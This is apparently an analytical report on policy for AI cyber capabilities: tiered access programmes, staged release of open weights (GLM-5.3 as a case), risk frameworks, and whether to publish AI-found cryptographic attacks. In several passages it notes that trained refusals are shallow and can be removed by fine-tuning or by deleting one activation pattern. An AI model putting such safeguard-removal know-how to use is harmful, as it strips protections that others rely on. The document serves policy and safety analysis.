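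### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes compared

Anthropic has three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software, Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for offensive testing. The table compares the two companies' rules in late 2026.

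| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Can apply for Defense only | Can apply for Blue only, with rare exceptions |
| Newest models with fewer refusals | Every tier, to different degrees | Red only |
| Offensive testing | Approved organisations | Approved organisations |
| Most restricted access | Specialized tier, up to 25 users, vetted with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval beyond Red |
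| Work for clients | After a further approval | Through a separate partner programme |
| Keeping no records of use | Only for organisations with an exemption | Needs a separate agreement |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in the access they give individual researchers. Anthropic lets approved individuals use Mythos 5.2, its most capable hacking model, with looser safeguards for defensive work. OpenAI loosens safeguards for individuals on GPT-6 Sol and older models, but keeps the standard ones on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

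In August, OpenAI tested how much the access tier affected its models' responses to requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting past a login or taking over more of a system than a user is allowed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, rising to 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the external filters that screened requests, but the model still refused because of its training. Blue users could get plenty of help with defence but almost none with building attacks.

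GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is under the tightest control. OpenAI rates its hacking ability Critical, the top level on the company's scale, and by default accepts API requests only from networks it has approved. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used the model to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. But OpenAI also rates Astra Critical, and the security lab Irregular found the two models broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks. The extra approval therefore seems to restrict access to a model that lacks refusals more than access to any unique skill.

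### Who gets chosen

Under restricted access, a private company decides who can use the best tools to defend themselves. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The first partners were mostly big American technology companies that already had large security teams.

Anthropic chose most of its June partners because an attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a small clinic that uses it benefits without needing access to the model. A company that can give only a limited number of partners access could reasonably start with the makers of the most widely used software.

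The same reasoning favours open-source maintainers, who are often unpaid and look after code that nearly every company uses. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that gating protects companies that can afford the compliance work and leaves independent maintainers "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". The developers have partly addressed this objection. Maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, where the target for a decision is two days. Anthropic also offers free scans of their projects and announced $35 million in credits for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

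But more reports of flaws can burden a volunteer who has no time to fix them. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Glasswing also had only about 200 partners in June, when Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

### What users give up

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a trade in which approved users accept more surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. The records of their use can be very sensitive because a security team's questions may reveal flaws it has not yet repaired, and a developer holding such records for thousands of companies would be an attractive target for attackers. Anthropic is preparing a system that lets eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control,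 but this will not help people who don't want an outside company involved. In July, Hugging Face could keep its evidence in-house only because it was running an open model.

Users also depend on a supplier that can change the terms. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027. If a company exceeds Anthropic's limit on approved staff, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. The US export order of June 2026 cut off access to Anthropic's newest models even for customers who had done nothing wrong.

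Competition reduces the risk of relying on one developer. Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without its usual limits on hacking, so a security team can hold approvals from several developers. However, all three developers are American, and one government could restrict them all. A hospital or foreign government that needs guaranteed access would be wise to keep an open model as well, even a weaker one.

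### Commercial self-interest

Both companies earn money from the arrangement they defend. Shao describes security as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to businesses. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of 2026, and the company's new chief revenue officer came from the security software industry. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI security to nearly double in a year, to $51.3 billion. AI developers help create the threat that drives this spending and then sell protection against it.

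Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal". Outsiders can't check his motives, so it makes more sense to look at what his proposals would do. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models, and in April the company gave up general sales of its best one. But a large company can afford tests more easily than a small rival, and limits on chips and distillation would hold back the Chinese developers that undercut Anthropic's prices.

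An outside body could make the choice of users less dependent on any company's interests. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation, bringing together companies and governments, might be ideal for running large projects like Glasswing in the medium term. Eight months later, Anthropic was still running its programme itself, and the US government was helping to vet only the top tier.

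## The case for widening access in stages

A developer can restrict a model first and open it later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, then sold the public a safeguarded model of the same class in June. Supporters of staged release want this to be the normal way to handle a dangerous model, with a new decision before each step. Publishing the weights would be one possible final step.

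### The most open option the evidence supports

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* is a short statement of this view. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published it on 31 July 2026, soon after releasing the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company had concluded that those two were no more dangerous than open models people could already download. The proposal matters more for the stronger models the company hopes to build.

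Widening access in stages means choosing, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. Some of that evidence is about the model: which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can run it, and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. The rest is about the world around it, such as whether organisations have fixed the security flaws in their software and can detect an attack in progress. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be safe to publish next year, even if nobody has changed it.

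Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders prepare by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse the models. So the developer starts with a small group of defenders and widens access as they learn. This process can't take too long, because defences built around an old model may not work against attackers using a newer one.

### What a developer can learn from each stage

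Staged release usually starts with hosted access for a limited group. Defenders use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and to work out how attackers might use it. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing and compares it to responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a software company about a flaw privately so that it can prepare a fix before the public learns of the flaw.

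Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This lets them build tools that the developer would not have built. For example, the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than ordinary hosted use because customers can train the model to do harmful things. But the developer can still monitor their use and cut off their access.

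Thinking Machines sells this kind of access through a product called Tinker, and believes it provides most of the benefits of openness. That overstates the benefits, because most of the research uses that Miller and colleagues identified require the weights themselves, and customers still depend on Tinker.

Vetted safety researchers can get white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internals. Researchers with this kind of access to open models discovered that trained refusals are shallow. Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its answer, and anyone with the weights can turn refusals off by removing a single pattern from the model's internal activity. Researchers can also test how dangerous a model could become by fine-tuning it, which Thinking Machines likens to crash-testing a car.

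The general public gets monitored access before any release of weights. Millions of users will try things that a few hundred vetted professionals won't, so the developer sees new kinds of misuse and can warn people about them.

A period of monitored access with no detected misuse is weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe. A person planning a serious attack has good reason to avoid a service that records every request and to wait for a copy that nobody can monitor. White-box tests are more informative because the testers can do what an attacker with the weights would do.

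### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI published a more detailed scheme in November 2026, the framework by Tse and colleagues. It asks developers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model, including which laws apply and whether anyone supervises it. Once the weights are public, this could be anything from a hospital to a criminal's own server.
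- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as an attacker, a careless user or a fault in the model.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through better network security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb.

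The framework measures capability differently for open and closed models. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of attack tasks with its safeguards on, and 40% after an expert has removed them. A developer that hosts the model can plan for the 5% rate as long as the safeguards hold. A developer that publishes the weights has to plan for 40%, or more if further training would raise the rate.

The threshold also falls because the developer can no longer choose its users. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published tricks for getting past safeguards, from skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove a safeguard, because a professional team can do it once and post the altered model for everyone else.

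The framework then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | Release it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously altered versions | Full publication of the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, gated access for particular uses, or hosted access while the developer considers publishing the weights |
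| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | None until the developer has evaluated the model again |

The usual protections for a closed model in the yellow zone are identity checks, filters and monitoring, which all depend on the developer controlling the service. Tse and colleagues note that safety training is the only protection that stays with published weights, and that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove it. A developer that ends a staged release by publishing the weights has in effect decided that the model belongs in the green zone.

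The framework lists the dimensions a developer should consider but gives no method for combining them. It recommends an overall judgement, with no separate test for each dimension, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to assess because the framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once, including those whose hospitals still run fifteen-year-old software. A developer in Beijing or San Francisco could easily judge resilience by the organisations it knows best.

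Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, even if each one looks acceptable, so they want developers to review the threshold periodically. Releasing models in stages doesn't solve this problem, because a developer could take each model carefully through every stage and still contribute to a large total increase in risk.

### Tiers that may never lead to weights

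In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose something similar but with less expectation of eventual publication. Under their scheme, most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it under rules like those of UK Biobank, which checks researchers before giving them people's medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never hold the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should withhold the model.

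Thinking Machines describes steps that a model might move through over time, unlike the tiers proposed by Özcan and colleagues, where a model might stay. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too capable to be safe in any tier, which would leave most of the world without access. They accept that this might be the safest outcome and consider withholding such a model "not a failure of openness."

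As with any restricted download, one leak from the download tier would make the weights public. The sandbox avoids this risk, but it also rules out much of the work researchers want the weights for.

They would also have government AI safety institutes help set the thresholds. Without common standards, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes something similar. In their example, Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a potential chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose, since a model can be better at mathematics and worse at virology, but nobody had run a common test that could show which model was more dangerous.

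A model with dangerous biological abilities might stay in a restricted tier for many years because biological defences develop slowly. A developer might avoid this delay by leaving some documents out of the training data. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols. In early experiments, this kind of filtering lowered models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and left unrelated abilities intact. But as Tse and colleagues point out, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool.

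### GLM-5.3

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. The company had firmly supported openness, and in July its founder, Tang Jie, said that AI security comes from openness, not barriers, as Popa reported in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (2026). Z.AI launched the model on 14 August but held back the weights, promising to release them in about two weeks, after it had assessed the model's security and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

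The reason was the model's hacking ability, which Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says "developed faster than we expected". The table shows Z.AI's results alongside the scores it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards working exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
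| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them, but it had more than tripled its predecessor's count of completed attacks in two months. Z.AI had only trained the same base model further.

The improvement was partly deliberate. Z.AI trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the surprise was how much the model also improved at building exploits. Z.AI had some warning, because CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. That model's weights had already been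 public for three weeks when CAISI made the finding.

### Who could use it in the meantime

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. In their account, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Wider access followed quickly. 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, reported on launch day that every subscriber to Z.AI's coding service could already use the model, as could users of several other companies' coding tools. Subscriptions started at $18 a month. Z.AI automatically redirected subscribers' requests for its two previous models to GLM-5.3, according to DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026), so some people probably used it without choosing to.

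The accounts are partly compatible. Z.AI told Reuters that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. The public therefore had a hosted model with safeguards, and selected partners had something closer to the full model. This resembles Anthropic's arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, except that Anthropic worked with defenders for two months before it sold a model of that class to everyone. Any head start that Z.AI's partners had over paying subscribers must have come before the public launch.

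Z.AI published the weights on the evening of 28 August. Li Zixuan, a company spokesperson, said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning, and requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That covers the largest cloud companies, which could serve the model to millions of people, but a criminal group running its own copy is unlikely to comply with the licence.

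The model is also much easier to run than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, which would take three 80-gigabyte chips, compared with about eighteen for K3. That is still expensive for a hobbyist, but the framework's "skilled developers" could easily afford it. The model's page on Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, though one user can account for many of them.

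### What the two weeks achieved

Z.AI has released very little about what its safety evaluation found. The *GLM-5.3* model card gives detailed settings for the capability tests, including time limits, but no safety results. It doesn't report how well the safeguards held up against fine-tuning, or how much better at hacking the model became once someone had removed them. Under the framework that Z.AI later helped to write, those results would show whether the weights belonged in the green zone. Tse and colleagues support their account of the case with Z.AI's own post of 14 August, which describes the company's plan but can't show that the company carried it out.

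Most of the safeguards worked only on a hosted model. Z.AI told Baptista and Chen that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can probably train away the refusals. Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

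The stronger argument for the delay is that it gave defenders time. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.AI launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan maintainers' code. But only 53 of those flaws were disclosed at launch, and the other 2,383 were kept confidential (baeke.info, 2026). Some of the confidential flaws may already have had fixes. Still, two weeks is a short time for volunteers to fix even a fraction of them, and from 28 August anyone with enough hardware could use the same model to look for the rest.

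After the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because when the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3, it achieved the most severe kind of exploit on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. That result is only mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3, because it scored 54.4% on the benchmark in Z.AI's tests, compared with 32.2% for K3.

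None of this shows that publishing the weights was a mistake. Z.AI may have run good tests with good results, but outsiders have to take its word for it, and the people who present the case as an example for others are not independent. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.AI. Wagner, who praised the delay in August, also gave feedback on the framework.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows that a developer can do better. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, commissioned and paid for this safety evaluation, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. However, Concordia AI published the assessment on 26 November, and Z.AI had already been comparing its own model with V4 Pro 0813 in mid-August. An evaluation like this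 would be far more useful for a release decision if it came before the release.

### When stages become a timetable

The main weakness of staged release is that a company can end up moving through the stages on schedule, whatever its tests show. Z.AI announced when it would publish the weights before it had finished the evaluation it was supposed to use to decide whether to publish them. The promise was conditional on completing the safety work, which is different from passing the evaluation. A company that has promised customers and the press a model by a certain date will find it embarrassing to announce that the tests went badly.

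Earlier delays also ended in publication. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full after nine months. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, citing safety, and released it the following month. A model that passes its tests should move to the next stage, so these releases don't prove that the reviews were a formality. But outsiders can't tell whether a model could have failed its review unless the developer says beforehand what would count as failure.

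Thinking Machines says its stages are "not a fixed sequence" that automatically ends in open weights. In July 2026 the company listed the most important part of its approach as open questions: what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should pause progress, and how to measure whether the world is ready. It promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Until a developer answers these questions, it can justify almost any decision as "the most open option the evidence supports", because it also decides how much evidence is enough.

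A useful stop condition would be fairly specific. Before testing GLM-5.3, for example, Z.AI could have announced that it would keep the weights private if a version without refusals completed more than a set number of ExploitGym tasks, or until maintainers had repaired most of the serious flaws in its ledger. Even people who disagreed with the number could then check whether the company kept to its commitment.

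Publishing the model, the last step, needs the strictest condition because it is the only step the developer can't reverse. A developer can reasonably widen hosted access on incomplete evidence and learn from the result. Success at the earlier stages may make the developer more confident about publishing, but publication removes most of the safeguards that made those stages safe.

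## Whether to publish algorithms and research findings

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish the methods behind it and anything the model has discovered. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies kept their methods secret.

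### How a method differs from a model

An open-weight model is useful as soon as someone downloads it, but a paper on a training method is useful only to people who can carry out a training run. Such a paper is therefore of little use to a lone criminal, though it can help a rich company or a government a great deal.

To AI developers, a good method can be worth more than any single model. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, a company with $100 million to spend can train a model that used to cost $200 million, then use the method again for its next model. Publishing the method helps every developer build its next model faster, including developers who take few precautions, but it doesn't give them the original developer's safeguards.

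Methods are also hard to keep secret for long. Researchers change jobs, and several laboratories often work on the same problem at once, so withholding a method may only delay its spread until someone else finds it. AI agents could shorten that delay. According to Coinlive, EigenCloud founder Sreeram Kannan claimed that two students using AI agents had reproduced about 80% of an undisclosed Google result over a weekend. The result concerned a calculation that a quantum computer would need to break the signatures protecting Bitcoin. Kannan was launching a public contest on the same problem, so the claim also served as publicity.

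### Bostrom on dangerous information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this subject much of its vocabulary. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He noted that people commonly presume knowledge is good, and that these hazards are easy to overlook because they are often subtler than physical dangers.

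Bostrom divided these hazards into many types, listed in the forum post *Types of information hazards*. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public.

A developer can remove the data hazard by publishing a result without the method. But rivals and attackers still learn that the result is possible, so they know where to spend their time and money.

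In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good for society. Companies may keep paying for research even if they give the results away, partly because doing open research builds what economists call absorptive capacity, the skill they need to understand and use other people's work.

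Bostrom's main worry about the longer term was that competitors racing to build superintelligent AI might accept more risk of catastrophe in order to be first. Openness could make such a race closer. A laboratory with a two-year lead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first. If it has published everything it knows, its lead might be only two months, and it would lose the race by spending six months on safety.

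Whether that outweighs the benefits depends partly on whose welfare counts, so people who agree on all the likely effects of openness can still disagree about whether to publish. Faster progress could help people alive today who would otherwise die before new medicines arrive. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has less reason to hurry and more reason to avoid a catastrophe that would prevent them from existing.

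Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good on either view. But developers can't always separate safety research from other research. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also helped make ChatGPT a successful product. The racing argument assumes that a laboratory with a comfortable lead would use it to work on safety, when it might use it to get further ahead.

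### Who gains from a published finding

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane, who later proposed structured access, and Allan Dafoe developed a more practical way to think about individual publications. They asked whether a published result would help people misuse a technology more than it helped others protect against misuse, and argued that the answer depends on several factors.

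**Would attackers get it anyway?** Publishing a finding adds danger only to the extent that it gives attackers something they would otherwise lack. They might discover the finding themselves, steal it or buy it from other criminals. Publication mostly informs defenders if attackers already have the finding, but it could give attackers the finding ten years early if nobody else would have found it for that long.

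A published result helps only the attackers and defenders who can understand and apply it. An intelligence agency can turn a dense mathematical paper into a working attack, while a small gang probably has to wait until someone packages the method as a tool. Defenders vary just as much, from large banks with staff who read security research to village clinics with no such staff.

**Is a fix possible?** One of the best arguments for publication is that it can bring more people to work on a defence, but this applies only if they have some chance of finding one. Programmers can usually repair faulty code, but it is much harder to protect people from a phone call that uses a clone of their daughter's voice.

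Whether to publish a flaw depends partly on how quickly a fix can spread. An automatic update can reach millions of phones in days, but fixing a flaw in a door lock may require a locksmith to visit every building that uses it. Burglars can read about the flaw in the meantime.

Some factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can favor publishing while others favor withholding, and the framework doesn't combine them into a score. A developer also has to guess at the most important factor, what attackers already know, because attackers rarely disclose it.

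### The comparison with software flaws

People in computer security have argued for decades about when to reveal a vulnerability. A common compromise is responsible disclosure with a deadline, often 90 days, after which the finder publishes the details. The deadline gives the software's maker time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. Once the details are published, other programmers can learn from the mistake.

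AI researchers borrowed this way of thinking. The title of Howard's 2019 essay on GPT-2, for example, included "zero-day threats", a security term for flaws that defenders have had no time to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but they deny that anyone can assume the same about publishing AI research.

Disclosing software vulnerabilities works well because an identifiable company can usually fix the flaw and send the repair to its customers. If a researcher publishes a better way to generate fake articles, no company can issue a fix, because the weakness is in how readers decide what to trust, and that can't be changed quickly. Disclosure is even less suited to methods that make models more capable in general, because defenders can't tell from them which attack to expect.

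Shevlane and Dafoe wanted AI researchers to draw on a range of neighbouring fields, rather than copy the habits of one, and then develop their own policies. Their argument doesn't imply that secrecy should be normal. By 2026, AI models were also finding real flaws in software and cryptography, so some AI findings had become much more like the vulnerabilities that the older disclosure rules were designed for.

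### The case for open science

Publication lets outsiders check whether a result is true and lets university researchers build on work they could never afford to do themselves. Keeping methods secret adds to the power of a few organisations to create advanced AI and decide its values. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought many people were justifiably afraid of a few organisations gaining that power.

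Cryptographers have especially good reasons to value openness, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. After Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks in July 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green discussed them in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), and Willison (2026) quotes his argument that there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks. Engineers were already replacing the internet's older cryptography with post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand quantum computers. Attacks published during this transition could reveal weak replacements before everyone depended on them.

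Green made an exception for the possibility that AI breaks all the hard mathematical problems cryptographers rely on. The argument is also weaker for systems already in use, because a published attack can do damage before anyone replaces them.

### What the laboratories publish

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has made the clearest reported change in policy. It introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a *Financial Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer work today.

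The report attributed the change to competition. Investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI, and DeepMind had become central to Google's plans to make money from AI. The embargo fits that explanation because DeepMind reportedly delayed papers with strategic value, whereas a company worried about misuse would screen papers for dangerous content. Six months is long enough to put a method into a product, and outsiders can't prepare for the method during that time because they don't know about it.

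Secrecy for commercial reasons can still have safety benefits. If Bostrom is right about racing, an embargo that protects Google's profits also keeps its methods from less careful rivals for a while. But the embargo would also delay any paper Google considered strategic, including one that could help other developers make their models safer.

OpenAI published a large amount of mathematics in October 2026. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) relayed an observation that cryptography was conspicuously missing from OpenAI's list of 376 papers, as well as reports that leading developers were quietly testing whether their internal models could break important systems. The omission alone was weak evidence of such tests, but by December OpenAI had confirmed that it was running them.

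In November OpenAI also published the record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated from these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

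Publishing a series of losses is a form of openness about capabilities. A rival can't copy a method from these figures, but it learns that much faster progress is possible and may spend more to catch up. Governments and independent researchers also learn this, and they have few other ways to see how quickly a private company's models are improving. The benefit seems to outweigh the risk as long as the company publishes such figures regularly, including when they are embarrassing.

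### Three discoveries in cryptography

Three disclosures in 2026 show how much the right amount of publication depends on the finding.

The first concerned HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for approval by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Birch describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. With this finding, an attacker could recover a secret key for the smallest test version in about 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, or about 67 million times fewer.

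According to Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research*, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It published the attack at the end of July. Anthropic says in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that it also checked the result with academics and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. The disclosure closely followed the usual procedure for a software vulnerability, and it worked because no production system depended on HAWK.

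Anthropic also worked with three universities on CryptanalysisBench, a public set of ciphers for testing how well language models attack them. The benchmark helps outsiders measure the danger, but a developer could probably also use it to train a model to break ciphers better.

The second disclosure came from Google DeepMind in November and concerned RSA, a widely used system for encryption and signatures. An RSA key contains a very large number that is easy to produce by multiplying two primes but hard to split back into them. DeepMind worked on old 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

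Antipov (2026) describes the attack more fully in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. The attacker needs access to a device that will sign data of the attacker's choosing. After about four billion signing requests, the attacker can forge a signature without learning the secret key. Another group had tested the attack in September, using 1,380 core-years of computing (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). Two of DeepMind's AI agents repeated it using 391 core-years, mostly because they wrote better software and organised the calculation better. They used a software imitation of the signing device.

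DeepMind published this research and a second paper on breaking many keys together. Breaking each additional key would take about one-thirtieth of the usual work, but only after preparation that takes as much work as breaking one key, and nobody has yet built the system. Full publication was reasonable because the attack was already known, NIST's recommendations had long ruled out new signatures with such short keys, and using longer keys solves the problem.

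The experiment also suggests that published methods are becoming easier to use. The September test took five months, while DeepMind's agents took under four days to write about 33,500 lines of code, run 336 experiments and fix their own errors. They still needed up to 300,000 processor cores, so the cost of computing was a bigger barrier to ordinary criminals than the difficulty of the method.

In December, by contrast, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI restricted access to their findings. They said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography in current use, and that they had told the US government and consulted it on what to reveal. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not indicate whether they had found the same weaknesses.

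The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to the three cases.

| | HAWK, July | RSA-1024, November | Undisclosed weaknesses, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would others find it? | Unclear; experts had missed it for two years | Another group already had | Quite likely, since two companies made such discoveries separately |
| Who could exploit it? | Nobody had a live system to attack | Groups with huge computing power and access to a signing device | Unknown; officials saw no immediate, widespread threat |
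| Is there a fix? | Abandon the scheme | Longer keys | Post-quantum cryptography |
| How quickly can it spread? | At once | As owners replace old keys and equipment | Slowly; the two companies had planned to take several years |
| What did the developer publish? | The attack and an account of the research | Both papers | The existence of the weaknesses |

Anthropic and OpenAI had better reasons for secrecy in December than anyone had in the other two cases, because a fix existed but most of the world hadn't installed it. Both companies brought their own migration forward to the first half of 2027. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", so secrecy might protect everyone else only briefly.

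### Options short of full publication

Delay is the simplest option. Anthropic's delay of about a month gave HAWK's designers time to check the attack. Delay is less valuable when nobody can use the time productively, and in formal models of delay, the result depends on who is catching up. A developer that delays a paper for safety should therefore be able to say who will use the time and how.

A laboratory can also publish a result without the details, but the weeks around the December announcement showed the drawbacks. In late November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was urgently reviewing the claim. On 2 December, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and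 Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

The next day, experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still change systems quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The companies issued their statement on 5 December partly to calm these fears.

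Attackers also learned from the partial detail that the older mathematics has weaknesses and that current AI models can find them. That is an idea hazard even without instructions for an attack. But the companies could hardly have asked the world to replace its cryptography early without giving a reason.

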